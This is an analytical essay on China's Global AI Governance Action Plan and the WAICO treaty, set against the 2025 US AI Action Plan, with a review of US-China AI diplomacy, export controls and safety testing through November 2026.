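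The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang proposed alongside the Action Plan, is more state-centred. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026, The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reported. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, China's Foreign Ministry put the total at 38 and said that China had been the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. No G7 country has joined.

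DENIC reports that the treaty gives no role to non-state representatives. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives a consistent account in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It says that a council of members takes the decisions and may admit other states and intergovernmental bodies as observers. The council can also create working groups, which might let companies and researchers take part, but the "joint participation" in point 13 would then depend on governments' willingness to include them.

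A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents. They gave it one point out of five for formal structure, counting a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. That score is now out of date because the organization has a treaty and a list of signatories. They correctly predicted that most members would be developing countries. They also predicted that membership would be open to any state, which SESEC reports is the case. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a mainly Western group, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

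WAICO could complement the UN or compete with it. Supporting the UN is one of its three stated priorities, and Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). DENIC calls it a "counterweight", and SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Guey and colleagues think it most resembles a caucus in which developing countries agree on a position to take elsewhere. That description fits the membership so far, but it would fit less well if WAICO began to recognize safety tests among its members, because companies selling to those countries would then have to meet WAICO's rules.

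## How does it compare with the US plan released three days earlier?

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025, and China released its own plan in Shanghai on 26 July. Despite the similar names, the US plan is mostly a list of tasks for the federal government, while China's plan makes proposals to the whole world and assigns no tasks to any particular government.

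### The US plan

The White House page *AI Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. In the plan's preamble, which Computer Weekly quoted, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. The plan sets out more than 90 federal actions (Good Morning America, 2025), grouped into three pillars.

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the text of the US plan's pillars in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the innovation pillar, agencies are to remove regulations, limit AI funding for states whose AI rules could make that funding less effective, support open models and speed up AI adoption. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centres and chip factories, and a stronger electricity grid.

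The US plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security, is the most relevant to China's plan. It proposes that groups of American companies jointly export "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would choose the groups, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals.

The same pillar proposes stricter enforcement of export controls, including checks on where advanced chips are located, and new controls on components of chip-making machines. It also calls on allies not to sell China anything that American firms are barred from selling there. If they do, Washington could respond with tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. A section on countering Chinese influence directs the State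 and Commerce departments to promote American values in international bodies.

The US plan names a lead agency for most of its actions. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. But federal agencies answer to the president, and Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the plan's release to carry out parts of it.

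### Was the Chinese plan a reply?

Graham Brookie writes in the Atlantic Council's collection of comments that the proximity of the two announcements "is no coincidence", but he offers no evidence. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, thinks the timing may be coincidental.

Each plan's release date has an explanation that doesn't involve the other country. Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave officials 180 days to submit a plan to him. That period ended on 22 July, the day before the US published its plan. WAIC, where China released its plan, also met in July in 2024 and 2026.

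Still, the order was public, so Chinese officials had six months' notice that an American plan was due around the time of their conference. American officials could also look up the conference's dates. Either side could have prepared with the other in mind without changing its own date.

The US plan's drafting is better documented than that of the Chinese plan, for which no comparable record is public. The US government invited public comments on 6 February 2025, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, and DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025) also mentions consultation with industry. One submission, Plummer (2025), *Strategic AI Action Plan for Sustaining U.S. AI Dominance*, came from a college student and includes a notice that lets the government reuse its contents in the plan.

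The Action Plan's contents suggest that most of it predates the US plan. Many provisions continue the 2023 Initiative, the 2024 UN resolution on capacity building or the Global Digital Compact, and the title had a precedent in the capacity-building "action plan" that Wang Yi announced in September 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also had a full English translation online before midnight on the day of release (Mok wrote that the text existed only in Chinese). Three days is very little time to write, approve and translate 13 points, but it is long enough to revise a sentence or a speech. Li Qiang's warning about an "exclusive game", for example, could have been a late addition. The drafters probably did not write the Action Plan as a reply to the US plan, but by 26 July Chinese officials must have known that people would compare the two.

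### The texts side by side

| Subject | US plan | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | American dominance in AI | Shared development and governance |
| Audience | Federal agencies; allies as customers and partners | "All parties", with special attention to the Global South |
| Infrastructure and energy | Faster permits, federal land for data centres, no premature closure of power plants | Clean power, a common computing standard, joint energy and water standards |
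| Open models | Support, partly for their "geostrategic value"; developers decide what to release | Support through cross-border communities; free flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| Safety testing | Named agencies and named risks | General calls for testing; mutual recognition of results |
| The other country | China is a rival whose influence agencies should counter | No country named |
| Means of execution | Lead agencies, export finance, procurement rules, possible tariffs | None assigned |

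Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* presents the plans as opposed visions, one "overtly nationalistic" and the other diplomatic. Its best examples include energy and regulation. The US plan would loosen environmental rules so that companies can build faster, while the Chinese plan proposes efficiency standards for AI's energy and water use. The plans also differ clearly on bias. Under the US plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would delete references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The Chinese plan calls for eliminating algorithmic bias and using AI against climate change.

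Some of this contrast comes from comparing a domestic programme with a diplomatic text. Officials instructing their own government will naturally mention national interests, while officials seeking foreign support will emphasize common ones. Mok similarly writes that China's competitive strategy is in its other planning documents. A domestic Chinese policy, such as the August 2025 "AI Plus" plan with its adoption targets, would be a fairer counterpart to the first two American pillars.

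The two plans disagree directly on international governance. The Chinese plan makes the UN the "main channel". The US plan lists the UN among international bodies and says too many of them have promoted burdensome rules or "vague 'codes of conduct'". On export controls, it calls for agreements among groups of allies rather than relying solely on treaty bodies.

### Similar policies in different language

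Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that the two countries' policies are converging despite the rhetoric. Both governments want faster AI adoption at home, more exports and more open models, and both treat safety as legitimate but secondary. The US reached this position as the Trump administration gave safety less weight than the Biden administration had, while China reached it by relaxing its earlier crackdown on technology companies and slowly starting to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

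The two plans are most clearly similar on adoption. The US plan identifies slow adoption by large organizations as the main obstacle to AI's benefits and calls for a "try-first" culture. The Chinese plan asks public bodies to lead by example. The two governments also want much the same thing on open models, although each would like others to build on its own country's models.

The argument about exports relies more on Chinese practice than on the Action Plan itself. Point 12 comes closest to export promotion, with a mention of "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", meaning events that introduce buyers to sellers. The plan has nothing like the American system of selected companies and state-backed finance.

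The article also describes the US plan as more specific about the risks of the most advanced models, which is clearly right, since point 10 of China's Action Plan has none of the detail found in the US provisions. Under the US plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is to test such models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is to lead research on interpretability and control. The plan would also set up a centre for sharing information about threats and require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

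The US plan doesn't require developers to submit models for testing. CAISI would test them "in partnership" with the companies. The plan also doesn't offer to share test results with rivals or accept theirs. Its clearest call for other countries to adopt American safety measures concerns biosecurity. China's plan does propose mutual recognition, but without any agreed tests.

One justification in the US plan has also become weaker. The plan treats risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have, which is useful only if there is time to act on it. Yao et al., citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by only 2.7% in March 2026. Although that figure doesn't measure time, such a small lead probably leaves little time to prepare.

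### Cooperation as a route to state control

Several commentators doubt that the Action Plan is as cooperative as its language suggests. Konstantinos Komaitis, in the Atlantic Council's collection, argues that China uses "sovereignty" to mean state control and UN bodies to spread it. Mok sees a precedent in internet governance, which states share with companies, engineers and civil society groups. He writes that China has tried for decades to give governments more power over the internet, and that AI offers a new opportunity.

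The Action Plan gives this reading some support. It makes respect for national sovereignty a principle and calls for a "multilateral" system, a word diplomats use for arrangements between states. But it also gives industry a role in writing standards and devotes point 13 to multi-stakeholder governance. The WAICO treaty is better evidence than anything in the plan because it gives non-state representatives no role. The United States, meanwhile, has not abandoned the UN's technical bodies. Mok notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio endorsed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American head of the International Telecommunication Union, for a second term a year before the election.

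The claim that China's diplomacy also helps to sell Chinese technology is more convincing, but it doesn't distinguish China from the United States. Kenton Thibaut, who makes this claim in the Atlantic Council's collection, also writes that the US plan is meant to create dependence on American products and that it describes partners largely as customers or obstacles. The two countries differ mainly in how openly they state their terms. The US plan says that buyers should join an alliance and that allies should follow US export controls. The Action Plan sets no political conditions, so any that exist would have to be in particular loans or contracts.

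Yao et al. give the fullest Chinese answer to such criticism. They argue that American export controls and technology alliances fragment global governance, raise costs and leave smaller countries with fewer choices. China, they say, is instead supplying AI as an international public good, and cooperation should help developing countries build their own capabilities without creating new dependence. Their criticism of the controls has some force, because a country that must follow American rules to buy American chips loses some freedom.

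Elsewhere in the same work, however, Yao and colleagues write that both governments develop testing frameworks, compliance templates and risk categories at home and then promote them abroad to "attract third countries into their respective ecosystems". Their claim is close to the argument in Just Security about convergence. It is a striking admission from a state-linked centre and hard to reconcile with the idea that only Washington is competing for influence.

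### The two governments in 2026

American policy on exports has followed the plan unevenly. One of the orders Trump signed on 23 July 2025 created the programme for full-stack packages, but the administration also loosened some controls that the plan proposed tightening. It let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and later moved to relax limits on the more powerful H200, according to Yao et al. They attribute the second change partly to corporate lobbying.

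The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026 with a new rule on chip licences. The rule conflicts directly with the Action Plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". But China's complaint about such barriers is less persuasive than it was in 2025, because in October 2026 China proposed export controls on its own AI technology.

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May. The trade board that came out of the summit seems to exclude advanced chips and export controls, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Some Chinese commentators, summarized by Asia Times (2026), claimed that Washington wanted the talks because China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries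 at the Shanghai conference in July. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months earlier, so the partnerships cannot have been the original reason.

Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but China's state news agency still used "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

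In the Atlantic Council's 2025 collection, Mark Scott suggested that the two countries might cooperate on technical standards, health datasets and lessons about power grids. They began instead with emergencies, which both plans had raised. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, before the second round of talks, that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

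Neither the Chinese nor the US government joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration of November 2026, though not joining one declaration is weak evidence of a government's wider views.

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
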